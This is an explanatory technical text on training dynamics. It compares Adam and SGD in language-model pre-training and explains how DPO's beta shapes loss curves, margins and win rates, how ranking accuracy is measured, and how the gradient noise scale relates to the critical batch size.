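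Studies in 2025 also found that SGD can match Adam when batches are small. Srećković and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter language model on 1.3 billion tokens with each optimizer. After they tuned momentum and the learning rate, SGD roughly matched Adam with 64 sequences per batch but fell well behind with 1,024. With batches of 16, SGD did slightly better than Adam on a 1-billion-parameter model. Smaller batches have noisier gradients, so the gap between the optimizers was smaller when there was more noise, the opposite of what the 2019 explanation predicts.

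For a given amount of text, small batches also allow more steps. Srećković and colleagues varied batch size and the number of steps separately. At a fixed number of steps, the gap between Adam and SGD grew with batch size, but SGD caught up even with large batches if training went on long enough.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern for text, images, DNA and molecules. SGD tended to do better at small batch sizes and Adam at large ones, and the crossover point depended on both the data and the network. But Adam did better at every batch size on the DNA data, and SGD beat Adam on one image network even with batches of 65,536. Three changes to that network's components turned SGD's 13% advantage into a 12% advantage for Adam. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no single factor explains the gap.

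An intervention in *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (Glentis, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a mechanism. The paper calculates the number by which each optimizer multiplies its averaged gradient. For SGD this is the learning rate, and training broke down when it was raised much above 0.5. For Adam it is η/(√v̂ + ε), which was mostly between 100 and 10,000. The paper traces SGD's instability to frequent gradient spikes, especially early in training, and to very large output-layer gradients for common words. Clipping both allowed SGD to use learning rates of 100 to 300.

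| 7-billion-parameter model | Learning rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.001 | 2.21 |
| SGD | 0.25 | 3.48 |
| SGD with both kinds of clipping | 300 | 2.26 |

The gap fell from 57% to 2.3%. This is good evidence that the low learning rate limited SGD in their setup, because they raised it without switching to Adam. But clipping each layer and each word separately also brings in some of Adam's rescaling. The clipping was light, affecting fewer than 100 of the 32,000 vocabulary entries for most of training.

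The 57% gap is probably larger than usual. Glentis and colleagues fixed SGD's momentum at 0.9, whereas Srećković and colleagues used 0.98 for their longer comparisons. Zhang and colleagues, who tuned momentum and clipped the overall gradient norm, found a gap of about 8% on a small language model. The models and data differ, but these results suggest that much of the larger gap came from SGD's settings.

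All of these language-model results come from pre-training and may not carry over to alignment training. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports surprisingly strong results with SGD in reinforcement learning on language models.

### Different solutions at the same loss

Two optimizers can reach the same training loss but produce models that behave differently. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and predicts "yes" if the sum is positive. Its only training example is (3, 1) with the answer "yes", and both weights start at zero. Gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the inputs, so they stay in the ratio 3 to 1, while sign descent moves both by the same amount and keeps them equal.

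The weights (3, 1) and (2.5, 2.5) both give a total of 10 on the training example, so their training loss is the same. But on a new input of (1, −2), they give +1 and −2.5, which are opposite answers.

This preference for some solutions over others that fit equally well is an optimizer's *implicit bias*. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the general result for logistic regression on data that a straight line can separate. Gradient descent and Adam both bring the loss to zero, but for a given margin of safety on the training data, gradient descent tends toward the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, while Adam tends toward the one whose largest weight is smallest.

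Vasudeva and colleagues studied small neural networks on artificial data with two useful inputs. One class formed a single cluster, and the other formed two clusters on either side of a center line. Gradient descent learned a straight boundary that used only the first input, while Adam learned a bent boundary that used both and came closer to the best possible one. They proved this difference for a simplified setting in which Adam keeps no running averages and so reduces to sign descent.

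Vasudeva and colleagues also compared the optimizers on datasets with misleading shortcuts, such as a colored patch that usually goes with the right answer in training. Adam-trained networks did better when the shortcut stopped working. The logistic case is cleaner evidence of a difference at equal loss, because its two solutions are known exactly and both reach zero loss. They don't recommend Adam in every case, since a preference for simple solutions can help on new data that resemble the training data.

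If a paper finds that a new alignment loss leads a model to rely on a certain feature, the finding may hold only for the optimizer the paper used. Comparing two methods at equal training loss doesn't remove this problem.

### Which claims survive a change of optimizer

A formula for a loss's gradient at given weights and data holds for any optimizer. But different optimizers reach different weights after the first step, so the gradients logged later in training can differ. The table applies this to some common claims about alignment methods.

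| Claim | Under a different optimizer |
|---|---|
| The method multiplies all gradients by a constant | True, but it changes SGD's steps and hardly changes Adam's |
| The method gives some examples more weight than others | Still affects training, though by a different amount |
| A GRPO prompt whose responses all score the same adds nothing to the reward gradient | Still true |
| A small DPO step on one pair increases its margin | Still true if the optimizer only rescales the current gradient |
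| The same step lowers the preferred response's probability | Can reverse |

The claim about the margin still holds because the margin's change is a sum of squares, one for each weight, and multiplying these squares by different positive numbers can't make the sum negative. The preferred response's log-probability has no such guarantee. In the earlier DPO example with two weights, rescaling made it rise instead of fall.

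If every prompt in a GRPO batch has tied scores and the loss has no KL penalty, the gradient is zero and plain SGD doesn't change the weights. Adam still changes them, because its averages carry gradients from earlier batches into u. In DPO, these earlier gradients can make a step lower the margin of a pair in the current batch, even though a step using only that pair's gradient would raise it.

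## Loss curves and reward margins in preference training

Papers on preference training nearly always plot the loss, and many also plot the margin or the ranking accuracy. In DPO, all three are computed from each pair's margin m, and the loss, −log σ(β·m), depends only on the product β·m.

A beta of 0.01 with a margin of 50 gives the same loss, 0.474, as a beta of 0.1 with a margin of 5, because the product is 0.5 in both cases. But training has shifted the odds between the two responses by a factor of e^50 in the first case and about 148 in the second.

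A flat loss curve can mislead in the same way. With beta at 0.0001, a margin of 100 lowers the loss only from 0.693 to 0.688. A loss stuck near 0.693 therefore suggests a stalled run only when beta is set to an ordinary value, such as 0.1.

### How far the model moves at each beta

In the derivation of DPO, beta multiplies the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a smaller beta should let the model move further. The optimum of the loss also moves further from the reference model as beta shrinks. If 75% of people prefer one response to another, the loss is lowest when σ(β·m) = 0.75, where m is the increase, relative to the reference model, in the log-ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's. So m is log 3 divided by beta, which is about 11 when beta is 0.1 and 110 when it is 0.01. But a real run takes a limited number of steps and may stop far from the optimum.

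Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, measured how far models move from the reference model. He trained LoRA matrices on Qwen3-4B with HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset, using SGD, the same learning rate throughout and five seeds for each value of beta. The final per-token KL divergence from the reference model was 0.04 with beta at 0.0005, 0.35 at 0.001, 0.83 at 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01. In a finer sweep of 14 values, it peaked at about 1.0 when beta was between 0.0025 and 0.003, then fell to 0.01 when beta was 0.3. Below the peak, a smaller beta kept the model closer to the reference model, the opposite of what the usual interpretation predicts.

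The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin suggests why:

dL/dm = −β·σ(−β·m)

Beta appears in the gradient both inside the sigmoid, where it sets the margin at which the gradient fades, and in front, where it scales the whole gradient. Under SGD, this scaling has the same effect as changing the learning rate. At the first step, the derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is −β/2, so the gradient with respect to the weights should be exactly proportional to beta. Kruzhilov divided the average absolute gradient entry by beta and got the same number to within about 2% over a 20-fold range of beta. This confirms the formula, but it is mainly a check on the code because the algebra allows almost no other result.

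To predict where a run ends, he assumes that training effectively stops once the derivative shrinks to some tolerance τ. Setting β·σ(−β·m) equal to τ gives e^(β·m) = β/τ − 1, so the final margin is

m* = (1/β)·log(β/τ − 1)

This holds when beta is greater than 2τ. If beta is smaller, the derivative is below the tolerance from the start and the model should not move. The table compares the formula's values for a tolerance of 0.0006 with the results of the finer sweep.

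| Beta | Derivative at the start (size) | Predicted margin | Measured mean margin | Measured KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 0.001 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.075 | 0.0375 | 64 | 22 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 51 | not tested | not tested |

At the predicted stopping points, the loss would be 0.357 for a beta of 0.002, 0.062 for 0.01 and 0.006 for 0.1, so anyone choosing the run with the lowest loss would pick the one with the smallest margin.

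The formula roughly matches the shape of the decline. Between betas of 0.002 and 0.01, the predicted margin falls by a factor of 1.5 and the measured one by 1.6. The predicted margins are about three to four times too large, which Kruzhilov expects because the formula gives the upper limit for one pair, while the measurement is an average over many. The formula also puts the peak at about 4.6 times τ, or 0.0028, but he estimated τ from this same sweep, so that match doesn't independently test the formula.

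The formula fails at a beta of 0.001. It predicts no movement there, but the measured KL divergence was 0.35, higher than the 0.29 he found at a beta of 0.02.

A run of limited length would produce a peak even without a stopping threshold. Suppose each SGD step raises the margin in proportion to β·σ(−β·m). An equation in the paper's appendix then implies that, after a fixed number of steps,

u + e^u − 1 = S·β²

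where u is β·m, and S combines the learning rate, the number of steps and the squared length of the margin's gradient, treated as constant. For small beta the margin is about S·β/2, and for large beta it is about log(S·β²)/β, so it peaks somewhere in between. This fits the low end better, since doubling beta from 0.0005 to 0.001 raised the mean margin from 16 to 28. The tolerance τ deliberately combines gradient noise, the decaying learning rate and limited training time, so fitting it can't show which of them matters. Training the small-beta runs for much longer would help to separate them.

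### Equal losses and different models

Two SGD runs with different values of beta can have almost the same loss curve throughout if the product of beta and the learning rate is the same. Kruzhilov compared pairs of such runs. The run with the larger beta has the lower loss early on because its β·m grows faster, but its gradient also fades sooner, so the other run catches up. The table shows four of these comparisons after six passes through the data.

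| Dataset and model | Betas | Validation losses | KL per token | KL ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Qwen3-4B | 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.521 and 0.522 | 0.81 and 0.28 | 2.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Qwen3-4B | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.583 and 0.585 | 0.085 and 0.008 | 10 |
| UltraFeedback, Ministral-3B | 0.01 and 0.03 | 0.662 and 0.659 | 0.72 and 0.12 | 6.2 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.005 and 0.015 | 0.661 and 0.659 | 4.1 and 1.3 | 3.1 |

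The first comparison averages four seeds, and the others use one each. The validation losses don't always match. On HH-RLHF, a noisier dataset, they differed by up to 0.03 earlier in training. The ratio of 10 is also less certain than it looks, because the smaller divergence is close to zero and Kruzhilov estimated it from a sample of responses.

In the first pair of runs, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with another language model as judge, was 48.6% with beta at 0.01 and 62.4% with beta at 0.02. The model trained with beta at 0.02, which had moved less, also scored about two points higher on IFEval, a test of following instructions that a program can check. The validation losses were nearly identical, at 0.521 and 0.522, so a developer comparing them could not have predicted the 14-point difference in win rate. The runs differed in both beta and learning rate, so they don't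 show that the extra KL divergence caused the lower win rate.

Kruzhilov proposes subtracting log 2 from the loss and dividing the result by beta, so that beta no longer sets the loss's scale. The new loss starts at zero for every beta and has its minimum in the same place as the original. Its derivative is −σ(−β·m), without the factor of beta in front. In a three-pass version of the UltraFeedback comparison, the new loss ended at −17.5 with beta at 0.01 and −9.0 with beta at 0.02, so it clearly separates the two runs.

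But the new loss measures how far the margin has grown, and a larger margin does not necessarily mean better answers. In the full-length runs with the new loss, the run with beta at 0.01 again had the lower loss, but its length-controlled win rate was 49%, compared with 63% for the other run.

### The matched learning rate, and AdamW

Under SGD, dividing the loss by beta and multiplying the learning rate by beta leaves every step unchanged. Kruzhilov used this as a control on HelpSteer3, training eight pairs of runs with beta at 0.01. The length-controlled win rate was 54.7% for ordinary DPO and 55.5% for the new loss, with standard deviations across seeds of about 2.4 and 1.4 points. No difference on AlpacaEval 2 or IFEval was significant.

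The control supports the claim that the factor in front of the gradient acts as a learning rate. It does not show that the new loss is better than ordinary DPO with a well-chosen learning rate, and Kruzhilov doesn't claim that it is. He also notes that eight seeds can't rule out a small difference. The control doesn't test what causes the peak either, because it uses only one value of beta. A sharper test would repeat the full sweep over beta with the learning rate adjusted to cancel the factor. If the factor causes the decline at small beta, the KL divergence should then keep rising as beta gets smaller.

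Most developers train with AdamW, which largely cancels a constant multiplier on the loss. This removes most of the effect of the factor in front, but the beta inside the sigmoid still determines when the gradient fades. AdamW also doesn't make losses comparable, because the optimizer doesn't change the loss formula.

As with any multiplier on the loss, the cancellation fails when beta is small enough for Adam's constant ε to matter. If r is the typical size of a weight's gradient divided by beta, the step is half its full size when beta equals ε/r, and 90% of full size when beta is nine times that. Kruzhilov estimates the beta that halves the step from the logged gradient norm of a Qwen3-4B run on UltraFeedback, with 33 million trainable weights and ε at 10⁻⁸. It was about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ early in training and fell to 4.4 × 10⁻⁸ by the end as the gradients grew. The usual betas of 0.01 to 0.2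 are far larger, so the cancellation is almost complete.

In AdamW runs with beta at 10⁻⁶ or below, the KL divergence stayed close to zero, while a run with beta at 0.001 clearly learned. ε may not fully explain this. By the formula, it should make the early steps at a beta of 10⁻⁶ only about 40% shorter than normal. The steps shrink more for most weights, because their gradients are well below the root-mean-square value used in the estimate, but something else may also have limited learning in these runs. The training loss also stayed near 0.693, but at such a small beta it would have done so even if the model had changed a lot.

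### When the loss and the win rate disagree

Within a single run, beta is fixed, so a lower loss means a better fit to the preference pairs, though not necessarily better answers. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that developers should judge a model by its win rate, the probability that people prefer its response to one from a comparison model. They prove that every evaluation satisfying two conditions is a form of win rate. The first is that when each model always gives one fixed response to one prompt, the score rises with the probability that people prefer the evaluated model's response. The second is that a mixture of two models scores the weighted average of their scores, and that the same rule holds for mixtures of prompts and of comparison models. A developer who cares mostly about rare, very harmful answers might reject the averaging condition,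 but both conditions are reasonable for ordinary preference data.

They then show that either the DPO loss or the win rate can improve without the other, for two reasons. The first is that the loss covers only the responses in the dataset. Suppose people prefer response A to B and strongly prefer both to C, and the dataset contains only A–B pairs with A labeled as preferred. The reference model assigns a probability of 0.6 to A, 0.4 to B and almost zero to C. If training changes these to 0.09, 0.01 and 0.90, the odds of A over B rise from 1.5 to 9. In this extreme form of likelihood displacement, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.154 with beta at 1, but the model now gives C, the worst response, 90% of the time.

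Sampling fresh responses throughout training would avoid that blind spot, but the loss and the win rate can still rank models differently. In Zhang and Ranganath's counterexample, people prefer A to B with probability 0.9 and B to C with probability 0.6. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they then prefer A to C with probability 0.93. The reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The table compares two possible trained models, with beta at 1 and the reference model as the opponent.

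| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B and C | 0.60, 0.07, 0.33 | 0.56, 0.43, 0.01 |
| DPO loss | 0.588 | 0.638 |
| Win rate | 69.3% | 70.8% |
| KL divergence | 0.874 | 0.863 |

Model 1 has the better loss but the worse win rate, and it has also moved slightly further from the reference model. The loss and win rate disagree because the loss measures how well a model's changes relative to the reference model predict people's choices. Between B and C, people choose B 60% of the time. Model 1 implies 15%, which wrongly favors C, and its loss on that pair is 1.22. Model 2 implies 97%, which correctly favors B but is overconfident, and its loss is 1.44. The win rate depends only on which responses the model produces, so Model 2 gains by producing B instead of C.

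The example proves that the two measures can disagree, but not that they often do in training. The gap is only 1.5 points, and a single choice among three responses is far simpler than a language model. Zhang and Ranganath also plot thousands of randomly chosen probability distributions, many of which pair a better loss with a worse win rate, but the distributions that gradient descent produces are not a random sample.

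In their experiments, they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on two datasets, using a judge model both to label the preferences and to measure win rates. DPO roughly matched the win rate that theory predicts for its optimum when beta was large, but fell short when beta was small. Reinforcement learning also fell well short of its predicted optimum. Across 72 variants of reinforcement learning that maximize some form of win rate, a lower training loss went with a higher test win rate, and this relationship was statistically clearer than the effect of beta or any other design choice they examined. The loss tracks win rate more closely there because it is built from the win rate itself. They don't plot DPO's loss against the win rate of a trained language model, so their results don't show how often the two diverge in DPO.

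### Ranking accuracy

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) provided some of that evidence in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. Their measure, called absolute ranking accuracy here, requires the trained model itself to give the preferred response the higher probability. It is stricter than the ranking accuracy in training logs, which is relative to the reference model. It is also closer to what the model would generate, because developers sample from the trained model and not from its ratio to the reference model.

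Suppose the reference model assigns the rejected response a log-probability c higher than the chosen one's. The trained model ranks the pair correctly only if training raises the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's by at least c. The loss on that pair must then be at most −log σ(β·c). With β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.313 for c = 10 and 0.0067 for c = 50, a gap that long responses can easily reach. The average loss can therefore fall substantially while the model still ranks many pairs incorrectly.

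Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on a dataset of human preferences. When validation loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly, and had mostly widened the margins of pairs that were already right. Most finished models from 2023 and early 2024 gave the preferred response the higher probability in fewer than 60% of pairs on common datasets. Zephyr-7B did so in 42%. Response length explains part of this, since preferred responses are often longer and longer responses have lower probabilities. When log-probabilities were averaged per token, Zephyr's score rose to 54%.

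They also tracked absolute ranking accuracy and win rate over one pass of DPO, with GPT-4 judging 500 responses. Both rose while the model's weights were still close to their starting values. Later, win rate fell even though accuracy kept rising and test loss kept falling, so an ordinary check for overfitting would have missed the decline. They found a similar pattern when they varied the weight of the reference model's term in the loss, with accuracy and win rate agreeing better in models that stayed closer to their starting weights. These win-rate results come from one small model and one dataset. They suggest that pushing the margin too far damages abilities learned in pre-training, but they label this explanation as speculation.

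Researchers still use ranking accuracy as a main measure. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, call it their "primary lens" on preference training, and they design a loss that gives larger gradients to wrongly ranked pairs than to correctly ranked ones. They argue that measuring win rates throughout training takes too many resources, and that ranking accuracy predicts later performance within a certain range of KL divergence. For this they cite the 2024 study, which measured distance in the weights rather than KL divergence. They don't say where the range ends, so a developer can't tell from the citation whether a particular run is inside it.

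Deng and colleagues also mistakenly treat the sign of the score in their loss as equivalent to standard ranking accuracy for most methods of this type. Their loss, like that of SimPO, the method they build on, divides each log-probability by the response's length. Suppose the preferred response has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −40, and the rejected one has 10 tokens and −30. The preferred response scores higher per token (−2 against −3), but as a whole it is about 22,000 times less likely than the rejected one. Accuracy based on per-token scores can therefore improve without an improvement in standard ranking accuracy, and vice versa.

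### What these curves can settle

Developers can reasonably use these curves within one run, as long as the model stays near its starting point. Beta, the reference model and the data are fixed, so most of the problems with comparing curves disappear. The results on Pythia-2.8B support this use early in training. They also show that the curves don't reveal when they stop agreeing with the win rate, so a developer needs to measure the win rate directly at a few checkpoints. Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate rather than loss for much the same reason.

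A few pairs can dominate the average margin. In Kruzhilov's HelpSteer3 runs with beta at 0.0025, the mean margin on validation pairs was 152, but the median was 87 and the top 5% of pairs had margins above about 700. A rising average may mean that training has widened the margins on easy pairs and left those on hard pairs unchanged. Plotting the median, or the share of wrongly ranked pairs that training has corrected, would distinguish this from a broader improvement.

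Loss curves can answer three narrower questions without any appeal to win rate:

- Divergence: if the training loss climbs above its starting value of 0.693 and stays there, the model fits the preferences worse than it did before training.
- Overfitting: if the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss rises, further training is making the model fit new pairs worse. A falling validation loss does not show that the answers are still improving.
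- Speed: with the same data, reference model, beta and loss function, a developer can compare how many steps two learning rates or two optimizers need to reach a given validation loss.

The last comparison doesn't work when the runs use different values of beta. Halfway through the first pass over UltraFeedback, validation loss was 0.566 with a beta of 0.02 and 0.573 with a beta of 0.01. The run with the higher beta appeared to be training slightly faster, but its KL divergence from the reference model was only a third as large as the other run's.

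## The gradient noise scale

A batch gradient is only an estimate, so the gradient norm in a training log includes sampling error. The *gradient noise scale* compares the size of that error with the size of the underlying gradient. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei developed it in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) to predict the largest useful batch size. One advantage over the plain gradient norm is that the noise scale does not change when the loss is multiplied by a constant.

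### From the loss to the noise scale

Let G be the true gradient, averaged over all the data, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the gradients of single examples. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of the gradient for each weight, and the sum of the diagonal is the trace, tr(Σ). The average gradient g of a batch of B independent examples has mean G and covariance Σ/B.

SGD changes the weights by −ηg. To second order, this changes the loss by

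−η(G·g) + ½η²(gᵀHg)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. Averaging over all the batches that the program could have drawn gives

−η|G|² + ½η²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

Sampling errors cancel in the first term but not in the second, which is quadratic in g. Noise therefore makes large steps costly, and a larger batch reduces that cost. With the best learning rate for each batch size, the expected fall in the loss is

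ΔL_max / (1 + N/B), where N = tr(HΣ) / (GᵀHG)

ΔL_max is the decrease in loss that a noise-free gradient would produce, and N is the full form of the noise scale. A batch of N examples achieves half of that decrease. A batch of N/10 achieves 9%, and doubling that batch nearly doubles the progress per step. A batch of 10N achieves 91%, and doubling that batch adds only about four percentage points.

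The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries, so McCandlish and colleagues simplify by assuming that it is a multiple of the identity matrix. This means that the loss curves equally in every direction. The Hessian then cancels, which leaves the simple form that nearly everyone measures:

N = tr(Σ) / |G|²

McCandlish and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic but found that the two forms usually differed only by a small constant factor. The full form can be smaller or larger than the simple form. Suppose a model has two weights, G is (1, 1), and the loss curves nine times as sharply along the first weight as along the second. If the single-example variances are 10 and 90, the simple form gives 100/2 = 50 and the full form gives (9×10 + 90)/10 = 18. Swapping the variances leaves the simple form at 50 but raises the full form to 82.

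The simple form also depends on how the model is parameterized. Because the formula squares gradients, the earlier tenfold rescaling of LoRA's two matrices would multiply one matrix's contribution relative to the other's by 10,000, without changing the model's outputs.

### Splitting a logged norm into signal and noise

The average squared norm of a batch gradient is

|G|² + tr(Σ)/B

The equation has two unknowns, so measurements at two batch sizes are enough to solve it. Suppose the mean squared norm is 1.35 at a batch size of 8 and 0.475 at 64. Then

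- tr(Σ) = (1.35 − 0.475) / (1/8 − 1/64) = 8
- |G|² = 1.35 − 8/8 = 0.35
- N = 8/0.35 ≈ 23

| Batch size | Mean squared norm | Signal, \|G\|² | Noise, tr(Σ)/B | Noise share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.35 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 74% |
| 64 | 0.475 | 0.35 | 0.125 | 26% |

At a batch size of 8, noise makes up about 74% of the squared gradient norm. The logged norm would be around 1.16, almost twice the true gradient's norm of 0.59. Increasing the batch size to 64 would lower the logged norm to about 0.69 without any change to the model or the loss.

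When a paper compares the gradient norms of two methods, the norms can be equal even if the noise scales are very different. If both methods have a mean squared norm of 0.85 at a batch size of 8, one could have a squared signal of 0.35 and a variance of 4, and the other a squared signal of 0.05 and a variance of 6.4. Their noise scales would be about 11 and 128. Similarly, a lower norm could come from less disagreement between examples or from a smaller average gradient, and we can't tell which from the norm alone.

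In large training runs, the two measurements require almost no extra computation. Each processor already computes a gradient on its own part of the batch, and the program then averages these gradients. The norms before averaging give the small-batch measurement, and the norm after averaging gives the large-batch one. Both must be measured before gradient clipping.

The result can be imprecise, because estimating |G|² means subtracting one noisy number from another. In the example, measuring the batch-64 value 10% too low would raise the noise scale from 23 to 28.5. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used batches of 1 and 64, and some of its individual estimates of |G|² were negative, which is impossible for a true squared length. The paper averaged over 4,096 batches before taking the ratio.

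Gray, Tiwari and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale*, simulated the estimator and found that, for a given amount of data, it is most precise when the smaller batch is a single example, while the size of the larger batch makes no difference. They devised a way to compute single-example gradient norms during training with little extra computation. In a 111-million-parameter language model, measuring only the normalization layers predicted the noise scale of the whole model well. They used these measurements to guide increases in batch size during training, which reduced training time by 18%.

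### The critical batch size

A developer with more processors can finish training in fewer steps by using larger batches, but usually has to process more data to reach the same loss. McCandlish and colleagues describe this trade-off with the formula

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

Training a model to a chosen level of performance takes S steps and E examples. S_min and E_min are the smallest possible values of S and E, and the *critical batch size* is E_min/S_min. For example, if a task needs at least 1,000 steps and at least 100,000 examples, its critical batch size is 100.

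| Batch size | Steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5,000 | 125,000 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| 400 | 1,250 | 500,000 |

At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum amount of data. The theory predicts that this size is about equal to the noise scale, suitably averaged over training. If so, one run could replace a search that needs many runs at different batch sizes.

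McCandlish and colleagues tested the prediction by training models at many batch sizes, tuning the learning rate separately for each, and fitting the trade-off formula to the results. The table compares some of the critical batch sizes they found with the simple noise scale, both averaged over training.

| Task | Unit | Critical batch size | Simple noise scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| House-number classification | images | 500 | 4,000 |
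| CIFAR-10 classification | images | 900 | 2,000 |
| ImageNet classification | images | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| House-number autoencoder | images | 40 | 2 |
| Billion Word language model | tokens | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Dota 1v1, a video game | frames | 3,000,000 | 300,000 |

This is good evidence that the noise scale predicts the critical batch size, because the critical batch size was measured in separate training runs and varies enormously between tasks. Most predictions are within a factor of ten of the measured value. The prediction for the autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, is 20 times too low.

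The agreement is too rough for fine comparisons. A twofold difference in noise scale between two alignment methods is no larger than many of the errors in the table. Some of the error might cancel when both methods use the same model and data, but a new loss can change the curvature that the simple form ignores.

### Direct measurements on newer models

Merrill and colleagues measured the critical batch size of two OLMo language models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, without using the noise scale. They took checkpoints from throughout pre-training and trained each one for 2 billion more tokens at several batch sizes. They scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one whose final loss was within 0.01 of the loss at every smaller size.

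In both models, the critical batch size was close to zero at the start, grew quickly and leveled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude below the critical batch size. Its trend over training resembled that of the critical batch size in the smaller model but not in the larger one. Merrill and colleagues conclude that the noise scale is not a reliable substitute for measuring the critical batch size.

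They then used their measurements to train a 1-billion-parameter model, doubling the batch size twice as the critical batch size grew. This took 43% fewer steps than training with the small batch throughout and gave a slightly lower final loss (2.543 compared with 2.549). The result shows that the schedule works in this setting, but it is a weak test of the exact measurements, because a run that used the largest batch from the start took 75% fewer steps and finished with a loss of 2.551.

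Part of the gap between the noise scale and the OLMo measurements comes from a difference in definition. Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenGNS* that a rule based on whether the loss recovers comes closer to finding the largest batch that doesn't damage training. The 2018 definition marks the point where data efficiency has fallen by half, which should occur at a smaller batch. This difference could explain a large gap more easily than it could explain the mismatch in trend on the 7-billion-parameter model.

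*OpenGNS* is a public dataset of noise-scale measurements from 433 training runs. The runs cover image classifiers, language models and diffusion models with between 11 million and 1 billion parameters, all trained with AdamW. Aach and colleagues varied the batch size and learning rate over a dense grid. They defined the critical batch size as the one that needs 20% more data than the smallest batch to reach the same loss.

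The noise scale generally rose with the critical batch size during training, but it tended to be too high for classification and too low for language modeling and image generation. Aach and colleagues suggest that uneven curvature may be responsible, since the simple form of the noise scale assumes even curvature and some tasks may be further from that than others. For example, the curvature of language-model losses is known to be uneven because most words are rare.

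The 20% rule also affects the comparison. By the 2018 formula, the amount of data needed is E_min·(1 + B/N), so a 20% increase should occur at a batch size of roughly N/5. A noise scale that matched the 2018 definition would therefore look about five times too high under the 20% rule. This probably explains much of the overestimate for classification, which largely disappears when the rule allows 50% more data. The 2018 definition allows 100% more data, not 50% as Aach and colleagues assume. The stricter rule can't explain the underestimates for language and image generation, because it makes the noise scale look too high.

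### How the learning rate changes the reading

The noise scale depends on the learning rate as well as the task. With a high learning rate, SGD keeps bouncing around on the sides of a valley in the loss, where the true gradient is fairly large. Lowering the rate lets the weights settle closer to the bottom. The true gradient is smaller there, but gradients still vary about as much from example to example, so the noise scale rises.

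McCandlish and colleagues used a simplified model of the loss to predict that the noise scale is inversely proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, a ratio they call the *temperature* of training. To test this, they changed the learning rate, the batch size or both to lower the temperature 16-fold partway through a run, then restored it. The noise scale rose about 16-fold each time and then returned to roughly its earlier value, both in an image classifier trained with SGD and in a language model trained with Adam.

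Gray and colleagues repeated the experiment on their 111-million-parameter transformer. Changing the learning rate moved the noise scale as predicted, but changing the batch size did not. The experiments are therefore strong causal evidence that the learning rate affects the noise scale, but the temperature theory as a whole doesn't hold for every model.

This effect is large enough that it can seriously distort comparisons between methods. In one set of *OpenGNS* language-model runs, multiplying the learning rate by 8 or 16 changed the noise scale by nearly a factor of ten. If researchers train with a new loss and a baseline at the same learning rate, and that rate suits one better than the other, the noise scales could differ even if the new loss did not reduce disagreement between examples.

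Using the best learning rate for each batch size removes much of this variation. When Aach and colleagues did this, the noise scale followed a similar path over training across a 16-fold range of batch sizes. At the same training loss, it was also about the same for models of different sizes. Larger models eventually had higher noise scales mainly because they reached lower losses. This agrees with the 2018 results on older language models. A developer could therefore measure the noise scale on a small model and use it for a larger one.

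The stability across model sizes was observed only in models using a scheme that adjusts initial weights and learning rates to network width, so that good settings carry over between sizes. Most settings also had only one run. A second seed for the image classifiers gave almost identical noise scales, but the critical batch size varied a little more.

A comparison at equal loss is also fairer than one at an equal number of steps, because the noise scale usually grows as the loss falls. Even without training, the noise scale depends on where the weights are. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) moved the weights of untrained OLMo 2 models away from initialization in random directions and found that gradient noise grew with distance.

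The trade-off formula assumes a suitable learning rate for every batch size. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained language models of up to 1 billion parameters at a constant learning rate, which was the same for every batch size. Smaller batches needed less data to reach higher losses, as the formula predicts, but larger batches needed less data to reach lower losses. A learning rate that is too high for a small batch can make the updates so noisy that the loss stops falling. The result therefore shows that the formula fails under this common way of training, but not that it would fail if the learning rate were tuned for each batch size.

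### Why the theory only partly fits Adam

The derivation assumes that each step is proportional to the batch gradient, but Adam takes relatively large steps on weights with small gradients. The noise in those weights therefore matters more than the simple form implies.

Consider a model with 100 weights. The true gradient is 1 for one weight and 0.01 for each of the others, and single-example gradients have a standard deviation of 1 for every weight. The simple noise scale is 100/1.01, or about 99. In a batch of 99 examples, the error in each weight's gradient estimate is about 0.1, so the first weight almost always moves in the right direction. For the other weights, the error is about ten times the true gradient, so they move in the right direction only about 54% of the time if the noise is normally distributed.

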